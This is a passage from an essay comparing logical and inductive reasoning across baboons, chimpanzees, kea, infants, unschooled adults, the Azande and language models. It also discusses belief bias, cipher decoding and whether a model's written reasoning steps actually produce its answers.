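Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues tried both versions with olive baboons in 2021. Four of nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. These four picked one cup out of four and then one of the remaining three. Three of them did better than chance on the second pick when the first cup was empty, but exactly at chance when it contained food. In *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?* (2021), Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw objected that these baboons had not understood that food in one cup ruled out food in its partner. The three researchers had found the same pattern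 in children aged two and a half to four.

Engelmann's chimpanzees showed the opposite pattern. They switched pairs correctly 85 per cent of the time after seeing food, but stayed with the right pair only 48 per cent of the time after seeing an empty cup. It would be odd if each species understood only half of "or", and a different half. A tendency to search near the last cup, or away from it, could produce either pattern.

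Jones and Call gave the test to 19 apes of four species. When the experimenter removed the first cup, the apes switched pairs 60 per cent of the time if it was empty and 69 per cent if it had food, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance. One young orangutan did far better when she searched for herself, switching 8 per cent of the time after an empty cup and 90 per cent after finding food. The researchers then mixed in trials with both treats in the same pair, where the right answers were reversed. On the ordinary trials, the apes that had done well before no longer responded differently to food and to an empty cup. They may have been following a simple rule all along, or the mixture may have overloaded them.

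A test that required less memory gave clearer results. In Jones and Call (2024), *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, nine chimpanzees chose between two cups, one of which contained a grape. Before they could look inside, the experimenter offered to swap their cup for half a grape. On average they accepted 11 per cent of the time if they had seen where the grape went, and 53 per cent if they had not. A chimpanzee that treated its guess as a fact would have been equally confident in both cases.

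In a later version, the experimenter showed the chimpanzees what was in the cup they had not chosen. They took the half grape about 13 per cent of the time when that cup was empty and 71 per cent when it contained the grape. They therefore used what they saw in one cup to judge what was in the other.

Jones and Call acknowledge that this could be a change in probability rather than a deduction. A choice between two cups probably can't distinguish these explanations, because Bayes' rule and deduction give the same answer once one of two possibilities is ruled out.

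### Before words

Infants' reactions suggest that reasoning by elimination begins before speech. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (2018) announced a study in which Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants aged 12 and 19 months animations of two different objects with identical tops. A cup scooped up one of the objects behind a screen, leaving only its top visible, and then the other object appeared. If the cup turned out to contain the wrong object, the infants looked at it longer, as if surprised.

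*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* argues that the infants probably did not just guess and then correct themselves. In this study, infants had to work out which object a person kept choosing in order to learn what the person liked. Suppose an infant guessed which of two objects was hidden, and guessed again at random if the evidence contradicted her. She would be right on the first guess in half of trials and on the second in another quarter, or 75 per cent in total. In the remaining quarter, she would think that the person had chosen the other object. Earlier research had found that infants do not attribute a preference to someone who chooses that inconsistently, but the infants in this study did learn the preference.

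The results for toddlers are less consistent. In Mody and Carey's study, children aged two and a half failed the four-cup test, but in a later version children of the same age stayed with the right pair 72 per cent of the time. Chan and Ganea found that children this age also succeeded if someone told them a cup was empty. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years used elimination to learn new words, to learn facts about a person and to work out who had won a race. A child who fails with four cups may therefore be able to make the inference but unable to keep track of the cups.

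### Weighing evidence and judging proportions

Induction needs different tests, because a good inductive reasoner should change its mind when better evidence arrives. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees do this. The animals chose between two boxes after receiving evidence that food was in one of them, then chose again after receiving evidence for the other. Some evidence was strong, such as seeing the food, and some was weak, such as hearing a rattle.

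Suppose, with invented figures, that seeing food multiplies the odds on a box by nine and hearing a rattle multiplies them by three. By Bayes' rule, a chimpanzee that starts with even odds, sees food in box 1 and then hears a rattle in box 2 should still favour box 1 by 9 to 3. If it hears the rattle in box 1 and then sees food in box 2, it should switch, because the odds now favour box 2 by 9 to 3. The chimpanzees kept to their first choice more often when the stronger evidence came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports two experiments with 15 chimpanzees in each.

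In a harder experiment with 22 chimpanzees, the experimenter undermined the original evidence. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which explained the rattle and so removed the reason to expect food in that box, or a leaf, which did not. The chimpanzees switched more often after seeing the stone. They also switched more often when what looked like food behind blurry glass turned out to be a picture.

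Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh their evidence. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective reasoning means being aware of why you hold a belief. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* points out that even an amoeba moves sensibly towards chemical signs of food, but nobody thinks an amoeba reflects. In the stone experiment, chimpanzees discounted a sound they had already acted on, which shows that they do more than follow signals. But an animal could do this by thinking about what was making the noise, without thinking about its own beliefs.

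Kea, parrots from the mountains of New Zealand, can also judge what a random sample is likely to contain. In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) showed six kea two jars of mixed tokens. The birds could exchange only one colour of token for food. An experimenter took a token from each jar, hiding one in each hand, and the bird chose a hand.

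| What the test controlled for | Good tokens in the better jar | Good tokens in the other jar | Kea above chance in their first 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 of 120 (83%) | 20 of 120 (17%) | 3 of 6 |
| Choosing the jar with more good tokens | 20 of 24 (83%) | 20 of 120 (17%) | 4 of 6 |
| Avoiding the jar with more bad tokens | 57 of 120 (48%) | 3 of 66 (5%) | 6 of 6 |
| Ignoring a barrier halfway down the jar | 20 of 24 within reach (83%) | 20 of 40 within reach (50%) | 6 of 6 |
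| The same, with a poor mixture on top | 20 of 40 within reach (50%) | 4 of 24 within reach (17%) | 5 of 6 |

In the barrier tests, each jar contained 40 good tokens out of 80, so a bird that ignored the barrier would have had no reason to prefer either jar. Three of the six kea also learnt to prefer an experimenter who deliberately picked good tokens. The kea practised between tests, but they did not improve over the first 20 trials of each test. In an addendum, Bastos and Taylor reported that a bird might have glimpsed a token's colour in 10 of the 432 trials they could check on video, which is too few to account for the results.

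*Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information* found that giraffes chose the container with the higher proportion of a favourite food, even when counting pieces would not have helped. Giraffes have small brains for their body size, so this kind of induction may be common among animals.

### Relations between relations

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that such results leave out what is special about human thought. They accept that animals notice perceptible relations, such as two shapes being the same, but think only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a person can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although a nest looks nothing like a kennel.

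The usual test of whether an animal can perceive analogies is to show it a pair of identical shapes and ask it to choose between another identical pair and a pair that differ. None of the new shapes match the old ones, so the animal has to match the relation between the shapes in each pair. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave this test to 29 baboons, six of which learnt it after thousands of trials, and concluded that animals can perceive analogies without language.

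Penn and his colleagues had already offered another explanation for successes of this kind. An animal can match displays by how varied they are, since only a mixed pair has any variety. In earlier experiments, animals had done well with displays of 16 symbols and worse with fewer, as expected if they were responding to variety. Fagot and Thompson used only two shapes at a time, which makes variety harder to notice but does not remove it.

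The same question applies to the kea. A proportion is a relation between two quantities, so a bird that compares 20 out of 24 with 20 out of 120 seems to be relating one relation to another. Penn's side could reply that the kea just saw which jar had the higher concentration of the right colour, as a person can see which of two cups of tea is stronger without calculating.

If Penn and his colleagues are right, humans would be the only animals that could study logic, though others could use it. Recognising that "heads or tails; not heads; so tails" has the same form as an argument about Ann and the museum requires comparing two sets of relations. A parrot might use elimination to find a nut, and again to avoid a hawk, without noticing that it had done the same thing twice.

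The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and denies that animals can reason logically, because he thinks logical reasoning requires thoughts about thoughts. On his account, an animal would have to understand that if one thought is false, another must be true. Rowlands replies that the animal only needs thoughts about the food, namely that it is in this cup or that one and that it isn't in this one. Rowlands seems right, since children make such inferences years before anyone tells them what a true statement is, and adults looking for their keys seldom think about whether their thoughts are true.

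### Reasoning after losing grammar

Human adults might still reason by silently manipulating sentences, which would make their logic depend on language even if a parrot's does not. To test this, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned the brains of 29 adults, each of whom did some of the study's reasoning tasks. They also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

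People in the scanner judged short deductive arguments. Each began with a conditional premise, such as "If the block is large, it isn't yellow." An easy argument might add that the block is large and conclude that it isn't yellow. A hard one might add that the block is yellow and conclude that it isn't large. People took longer over the hard arguments and made more mistakes. The brain's language areas were active as people read both kinds, but no more active for the hard ones.

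In the induction task, people saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. The language areas responded slightly more when people were looking for a rule than when they were applying one, but the difference in their response between reading sentences and reading nonsense words was more than four times as large. Looking for a rule mainly engaged a network that supports many kinds of demanding tasks. The hard deductions engaged different areas, so induction and deduction seem to rely on partly separate brain systems.

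The two men, S.A. and G.S., scored at or near chance on grammar tests and struggled to tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which was normal for people of their age. On a test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average.

Kean and colleagues conclude that adults neither use nor need language to reason logically. The evidence is better for induction than for deduction, because the pattern test requires both and neither man took a test of deduction alone. There were only two patients because such severe aphasia is rare. Both had spoken normally for decades before their brain damage, so their scores cannot show whether a child could learn to reason without language. The infants and Griffin are better evidence on that point, though only for simple inferences.

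### White bears and unfamiliar premises

Even healthy adults who all have language do not treat a logical puzzle the same way. In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria visited villages in Uzbekistan where many people had never been to school. In *Cognitive Development*, he described telling a villager that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there were.

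The man said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place had its own animals. When Luria pressed him, he answered that if a man of sixty or eighty had seen a white bear and told people about it, they could believe him, but he had never seen one, so he couldn't say.

The villager's refusal contains an argument, even though it looks like a failure of deduction. Only somebody who has seen the bears, or has heard about them from a reliable witness, can say what colour they are. He had done neither, so he couldn't say. He correctly applied a strict rule about when to trust a stranger's statement. Villagers like him were much more willing to draw conclusions about familiar things, such as whether cotton would grow in a cold, damp country. They may also have had good reasons to be careful, since the questions came from an outsider while the Soviet government was forcing farmers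 into collectives.

The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner found similar replies among Kpelle farmers in Liberia in the 1970s. She told one farmer that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, and asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. The farmer said he could answer if he knew Mr Smith in person, but he did not know him, so he could not. He too refused to reason from the premises and gave a logical reason for refusing.

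In both places, people who had been to school were much more willing to answer from the premises alone. A child working out how many apples are left in an arithmetic problem has to accept that there were apples, so school teaches people to accept a premise for the sake of argument. Dutilh Novaes also considers this a skill that deduction requires. School could teach people to deduce as well, but an experiment in Brazil suggests that many can already do so without much schooling. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) found that more adults with little or no schooling drew the right conclusions when told that the premises described a distant planet. Such a brief instruction could hardly have taught them logic, but it could have made clear that they were not being asked what they knew about the Earth.

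### Witches and their relatives

The case that philosophers cite most often is a belief about witchcraft. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s, and described their beliefs in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). They held that a witch has a substance in his belly, which relatives could look for after his death, and that a man inherits it from his father. The men of a clan trace their descent from one ancestor through the male line. A visitor might therefore argue:

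1. This man had the substance, so his father had it, and so did his father's father, all the way back to the founder of the clan.
2. Every man in the clan descends from the founder through his father, so every man in the clan has it.

By the same argument, one man without the substance would clear his whole clan. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande saw the sense of this but did not accept the conclusion. In practice, they suspected only a known witch's close relatives.

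The Azande had ways to avoid the conclusion that didn't require a different logic, though some philosophers have taken the case to show that they used one. A witch's relatives could say that he was illegitimate, so his having the witchcraft substance proved nothing about them. The Azande also believed that the substance could stay "cool" and do no harm all a man's life, so a man could have it without acting as a witch. Both replies reject or weaken a premise, which would be unnecessary if the argument were invalid. If the Azande left some of the conflict unresolved, they did what Harman thought any sensible person might do with a contradiction that makes no practical difference. Quine would have checked the translation of "witch" before concluding that the Azande used a different logic.

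The Azande also tested for contradictions. To find out whether someone was guilty, they gave poison to a chicken and asked the poison to kill it if the answer was yes. They then gave poison to a second chicken and asked the poison to spare it if the first answer was true. If both chickens died or both survived, the test had failed, and the Azande blamed bad poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft. They would not have needed the second test if they had been content with contradictions.

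The Azande's trust in the oracle is a more serious difference than the argument about clans, because most people elsewhere do not think poisoned chickens are evidence of guilt. Their explanations also made it hard for any failure to count against the oracle in general. This may be bad induction, but they consulted the oracle to find out who had really harmed them, which is also what a detective would try to find out.

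### What related minds can show

All of these subjects are related. The villagers Luria studied and the people who wrote logic textbooks belong to one species, and chimpanzees are its close relatives. If they all reason by elimination, they may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Lorenz compared very different animals to independent witnesses, but because these subjects are closely related, their agreement may not be independent evidence.

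The parrots are more distant relatives, separated from humans by more than 300 million years of evolution, and their brains have a very different structure. If our last common ancestor with them could not judge proportions or rule out hiding places, these abilities evolved at least twice, which would support the idea that similar problems lead minds to similar methods. But nobody knows whether that ancestor had these abilities. Parrots and people also both have brains made of neurons and live among solid objects that stay where they are put.

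The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. One parrot that can deduce is enough to refute the claim that only humans can, although sceptics still doubt that the method used by the parrot Griffin counts as deduction. But studies of animals and people, however many there are, cannot establish that every possible mind must deduce.

A different standard of reasoning would also be hard to detect with these tests, because the experimenters decide in advance which cup is right. An animal that reasoned by another standard would just get a low score. But the animals' behaviour gives some reason to accept the scoring. A chimpanzee that chooses an empty cup gets no grape, and when the experimenters make the problem easier, it chooses the cup with the grape more often.

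## How language models reason compared with people

Unlike a parrot or a chimpanzee, a language model shares no evolutionary ancestor with people and has never looked for food in a cup. It learnt most of what it knows about cups, coins and mushrooms from human writing.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. In the second, called reinforcement learning, it receives problems and writes out intermediate steps and then an answer. A program checks the answer, and the training makes the model more likely to produce text that ends in right answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) credits this combination of stages with most recent advances in machine reasoning. However, a bad argument that happens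 to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a good one. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in this procedure guarantees that the steps are correct.

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps also lets it do more computation and use its earlier results, much as a person uses scrap paper. Its other limits differ from ours. As Griffiths noted, it can train on many lifetimes of data, but it usually doesn't retain what it works out in a conversation unless someone saves the text.

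By late 2026, such systems were proving major open conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Researchers still disagree about how the models find these proofs.

### Belief and validity

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. The standard test uses syllogisms, arguments with two premises that connect three categories. One example is "No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; therefore ..." This argument is valid, and its conclusion is easy to believe. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives another valid argument, but its conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, is harder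 to believe. Swapping them only in the premises gives an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave arguments like these to 120 students in three experiments. They told the students to assume the premises were true and to accept a conclusion only if it had to follow from them. The table shows how often the students accepted each kind of argument.

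| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, an argument's validity made a large difference to how often students accepted unbelievable conclusions, but no difference for believable ones. Perhaps this is because people check an argument more carefully when they dislike its conclusion.

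In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Students who accepted one argument were about as likely to accept the other (9 of 16) as those who rejected the first (8 of 16). The students therefore did not divide into logical and illogical people, and Evans and his colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person.

Early language models showed the same bias. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models such as GPT-3.5 on new problems, written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, and syllogisms that were hard for people were often hard for the models too. But on Wason's card puzzle, the larger models generally did better than people and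 made different mistakes.

By 2025 the best models showed almost none of the bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, some with invented words such as "blargs". On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted. For the four most accurate models, the gap was less than 2 points. For the students in the 1983 experiments, it was 65 points in the first experiment and 39 in the second.

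The average belief bias of 10.8 points is hard to interpret because the researchers counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. This made 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group invalid and 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group valid. A program that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, and so appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. The model with the largest measured bias, 47 points, called most arguments invalid. The result for the best models is more reliable, since they got nearly everything right.

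Poddar and her colleagues also concluded that the best models judge plausibility poorly, because the models' answers matched the believability labels only about 52 per cent of the time. But the researchers had asked the models only about validity. Answers that were all logically correct would have matched those labels in 82 of 160 cases, or 51 per cent.

Newer models still have related biases. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models update their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with their earlier beliefs. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type, though the bias largely disappeared in one model when it wrote out extended reasoning.

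Some researchers doubt that belief bias is always a fault. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* (Cruz, Hayes and colleagues) argues that probabilistic theories of reasoning need not contrast logic with belief. Suppose someone says that all mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk. A sensible listener uses what she knows about whales to reject the first premise. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be unfair to criticise models for this bias, since human reasoning also includes drawing tentative conclusions from limited information.

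In Harman's terms, the listener refuses the inference but can still accept the implication. This defence is weaker for the 1983 students, because their instructions told them to take the premises as true. They may have judged whether to believe the conclusion instead of whether it followed, but they did not have a different standard of validity. The best models differ from the students in procedure, because they separate these two questions more reliably.

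### Learning a rule from examples

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares how people and models learn rules, using an experiment that other researchers had already run with people. The learner sees a set of up to five objects of various sizes, colours and shapes, and guesses which are "wudsy", an invented word. The learner is then told the right answers and moves on to the next set. There were 25 sets for each of 112 rules. Some rules needed only "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or small". Others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the only blue object". The models received the objects as written descriptions. The table gives accuracy over the last quarter of the objects.

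| | Rules with "and", "or" and "not" | Rules about the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B, a small model | 97% | 78% |

Both models are old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can learn. The way GPT-4 described its rules is a more lasting result. When the true rule was "a circle that is not blue", GPT-4 gave "a green or yellow circle". The experiment had only three colours, so the two rules picked out the same objects, but they would give different answers for a red circle. No example in the experiment could show which rule was right, so this is the kind of difference in concepts that Goodman described.

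GPT-4's stated rules agreed with about 96 per cent of its own answers, but they were often long lists. When the true rule was "the same colour as all other objects of the same shape", GPT-4 gave "blue, or a triangle, or a green circle, or a yellow rectangle", which fitted only 58 per cent of the examples. A program that used Bayes' rule to search for logical formulas found the true rule. People may make lists too, but the descriptions they gave the original researchers were too vague to show whether they did.

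Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma further on examples of people's answers. On new lists of objects, it predicted better than the Bayesian program how people's guesses would change from one object to the next, accounting for 85 per cent of the variation. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it made fewer mistakes but resembled people less, accounting for only 58 per cent. So a model can learn to imitate human induction closely when it is trained on people's answers. Training on people's answers also helped with 20 rules left out of the training, but it hardly helped with rules about which colour was in the majority, an idea that none of the training rules used.

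A model can also appear to learn from examples when it is remembering the answer. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) asked models to work out grammatical features of 127 languages from sentences paired with English translations. One model, Gemma 4, could name the language 64 per cent of the time, and the content of the sample made little difference to the models' accuracy. The researchers then put the foreign sentences into a cipher, and Gemma 4 could no longer name any of the languages. The sample now affected its accuracy, which rose by 2.8 points with 128 sentence pairs instead of 16. Shuffling the 128 pairs so that the translations no longer matched lowered it by 5.3 points.

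These effects are small, but they show that the model could learn from the sample when it could not recall the answer. A linguist who recognises Finnish doesn't work out its grammar from a few sentences either. Like the model's, her advantage over somebody who has never heard of Finnish comes from having more evidence.

Models also do well when they have little evidence. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) gave people and models the clues from a detective game in instalments. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5 per cent. Models trained for reasoning had an advantage early in a case, when there were few clues, but models did worse on longer cases.

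### Probable answers are easier

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "coin" becomes "pbva". Decoding takes the same steps for any message, so a perfect decoder would be equally accurate on likely and unlikely messages.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that language models, which learn by predicting each word from the words before it (autoregression), should do better when the right answer is probable text. When asked to decode ciphers, GPT-4 sometimes replaced the real message with a familiar saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

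In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, the first OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning. The model did much better than earlier ones, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable.

How common the task was also mattered. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that people on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle solutions. A shift of 12 is rare. o1 did about equally well on both shifts when the messages were highly probable, but it did better on the common shift when they were less probable. It also formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than for first letters.

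It is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 would show the same effect on ciphers, and a model that can run a program could decode them exactly. There is recent evidence of a similar effect in probability puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models were almost perfect on the usual versions of famous puzzles but did significantly worse when the same mathematics appeared in a different story.

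Favouring probable text can be reasonable. Someone who has copied a message by hand and reads "I left my keys at hone" should suspect a slip and read "home". Similarly, a decoder that sometimes gets a letter wrong should, by Bayes' rule, take account of which messages people are likely to send. This improves its accuracy on average but causes more errors on unusual messages. Favouring probable text is a difference in procedure, and the cipher still determines which answers are wrong.

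### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The steps a language model writes out when it reasons may not have led to its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by removing a step and checking whether the answer changed. For most of the models, most steps were "decorative", meaning that removing one did not change the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, with between 74 and 88 per cent of its steps necessary on five of six tasks.

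A step may have contributed to the answer even if the answer would be the same without it. A person who adds a column of figures twice could leave out either addition and get the same total, and a model may be able to work out a missing step from the remaining ones. So this test may understate how much the steps matter.

In another test, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced all the steps that a model had written for one problem with steps of similar length that it had written for another. The original answer became less probable in every model tested, so the content of the steps affects the answer, and the steps do more than give the model extra time to compute. This does not show that the original steps record how the model reached its answer, because the irrelevant argument might have distracted it.

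Other results suggest that the content of the steps can matter little. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse at a formal reasoning task. In another experiment, from New York University, strings of dots worked as well as readable steps. These experiments show what is possible in particular settings, while the substitution test looked at steps that models had written for themselves. The results are compatible if models can use readable steps but do not always need them.

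People's accounts of their own thinking are not fully reliable either. In the 1983 experiments, students who rejected a valid argument because of its conclusion often explained themselves with facts unrelated to the premises. Evans and his colleagues thought some of these explanations were rationalisations. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people give reasons mainly to persuade others.

The validity of a written argument does not depend on whether it caused the answer. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.7 per cent of 300 logic problems correctly, and its written reasoning was complete in all of those cases. A reader can check such an argument without knowing what happened inside the model, just as she can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician thought of it. But she cannot assume that the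 model will reason the same way next time.

### Steps that people cannot read

Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so it does little to make a model's reasoning steps readable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and the model tended to mix English and Chinese in its steps. DeepSeek then used extra data and filtering to make the steps of the next version, R1, easier to read. Kambhampati and colleagues see this as a mistake, because readable text encourages people to trust steps that may not explain the answer.

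Reasoning in a mixture of two languages differs only in procedure, and a bilingual reader could follow it. Dots are harder to interpret, because whatever they help the model compute happens in its internal numbers. The model might be using ordinary concepts there, or it might be using what Pierucci and colleagues imagine as xeno-representations, for which people have no adequate concept. We can't tell which from unreadable text alone.

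Companies also keep some readable steps private. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the steps behind its unit distance proof. Mathematicians can accept the proof without seeing the original steps, but outsiders have less evidence about how the model found it.

### Whether this is reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model which imitates a person thinking aloud can really be reasoning. It writes down a possible line of argument, tests it, finds errors and continues from what it has written. They think this makes it out of date to call language models "stochastic parrots", a popular description that Emily Bender and her colleagues used in 2021 to mean that models put together probable words without understanding them. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model can get new information from its own text. Kempt and Lavie accept that models lack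 common sense and direct experience of the world, and that their reasoning can break down as a result.

Whether a model's simulated reasoning is real reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means. If it means getting from premises to what follows from them, an accurate simulation is the real thing. It is like a simulated calculation, which still gives the right total, rather than a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. If reasoning means revising one's beliefs, as it did for Harman, then a model reasons only if it has beliefs, and its written steps alone cannot show whether it does. Mercier and Sperber's definition requires conscious thought about reasons, which is even harder to establish.

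Researchers disagree about how the models work. Quanta Magazine reports Kambhampati's view that they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He calls it "approximate retrieval". On this account, the steps a model writes out help it find and combine pieces of arguments from its training, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model behind the unit distance proof reasoned as a human would, and that some well-known failures came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete.

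The proof counts against the simplest version of the pattern-matching view, because nobody had published a solution for the model to retrieve. Kambhampati can reply that the model retrieved familiar techniques and combined them in a new way. Human mathematicians do this too, so the reply makes it harder to say what models lack. The disagreement is easier to test on unfamiliar problems. If models mainly retrieve, they should do worse on problems less like those in their training, even when the logic is no harder. The results on disguised puzzles and rare ciphers support that prediction, but the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar problems has narrowed as models have improved.

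Wu (2026), in *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, argues more generally that further statistical learning will not produce deduction unless the system's representations are reorganised. She claims that loose associations are enough for induction, but that deduction needs a stricter internal structure. For example, a syllogism about whales fails if the meaning of "mammal" shifts slightly between premises. The system must also distinguish "all A are B" from "all B are A", and keep track of how categories relate from one step to the next.

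Wu leaves open the possibility that a neural network could have this structure, so the near-perfect scores on syllogisms might mean that training has produced it or that the models do well enough without it. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to look inside the models or test whether errors build up in longer arguments, as Wu predicts. Her claim becomes very hard to refute if every success counts as evidence that the structure is there.

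Willert's view that a thinker can make logical mistakes, provided that it accepts correction, suggests testing whether a model accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. Accepting every correction would show only that the model was compliant. Models often correct their mistakes when someone points them out, but in the study of probability puzzles, wrong suggestions also led them away from right answers, as they can with people.

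None of these experiments gives evidence of a different standard of reasoning, but the way the models are trained makes such evidence unlikely. The people who write the checking programs decide which answers earn a reward, so the models' agreement with people about logic is not independent. An engineer could reverse the rewards and train a model to say "heads" whenever the premises imply "tails". But to give the wrong answer every time, the model would still have to distinguish when "tails" follows from when it does not, and anyone who knew about the reversal could use its answers to find the valid conclusions.

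## How to judge reasoning that humans cannot follow

A language model trained to reverse its conclusions would score zero on a logic test, and an examiner who relied on the score alone would wrongly decide that it couldn't reason. Researchers who study animals, infants and machines have learnt to watch for this kind of mistake. When reasoning is too long or strange to follow, people can still check its results, though proofs are much easier to check than predictions.

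### What a failed test shows

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Somebody who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that anyone comparing people with machines should make this distinction, as psychologists who study infants already do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

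A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may be unable to make the sounds of English, so researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and teach him American Sign Language. He learnt some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone used the second in an experiment with meaningless patterns that image classifiers confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A person can say that such a picture shows nothing, but a classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list. When the researchers made people choose from a list too, people guessed the machine's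 labels with high accuracy, even though those labels seem to show that classifiers see nothing the way people do.

We can also misjudge other minds by comparing them with an inflated picture of human ability, a habit Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. For example, human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so a child who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it from different angles, and her brain may replay them during sleep. Buckner thinks it would be fair to count tens of thousands of examples, yet critics often say that a neural network needs millions of pictures to learn what a child learns from one toy. In logic, too, nobody concludes that the students who made mistakes in the 1983 experiments on syllogisms couldn't reason, but a model that made the same mistakes would get little credit for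 reasoning.

### Two ways to underrate a machine

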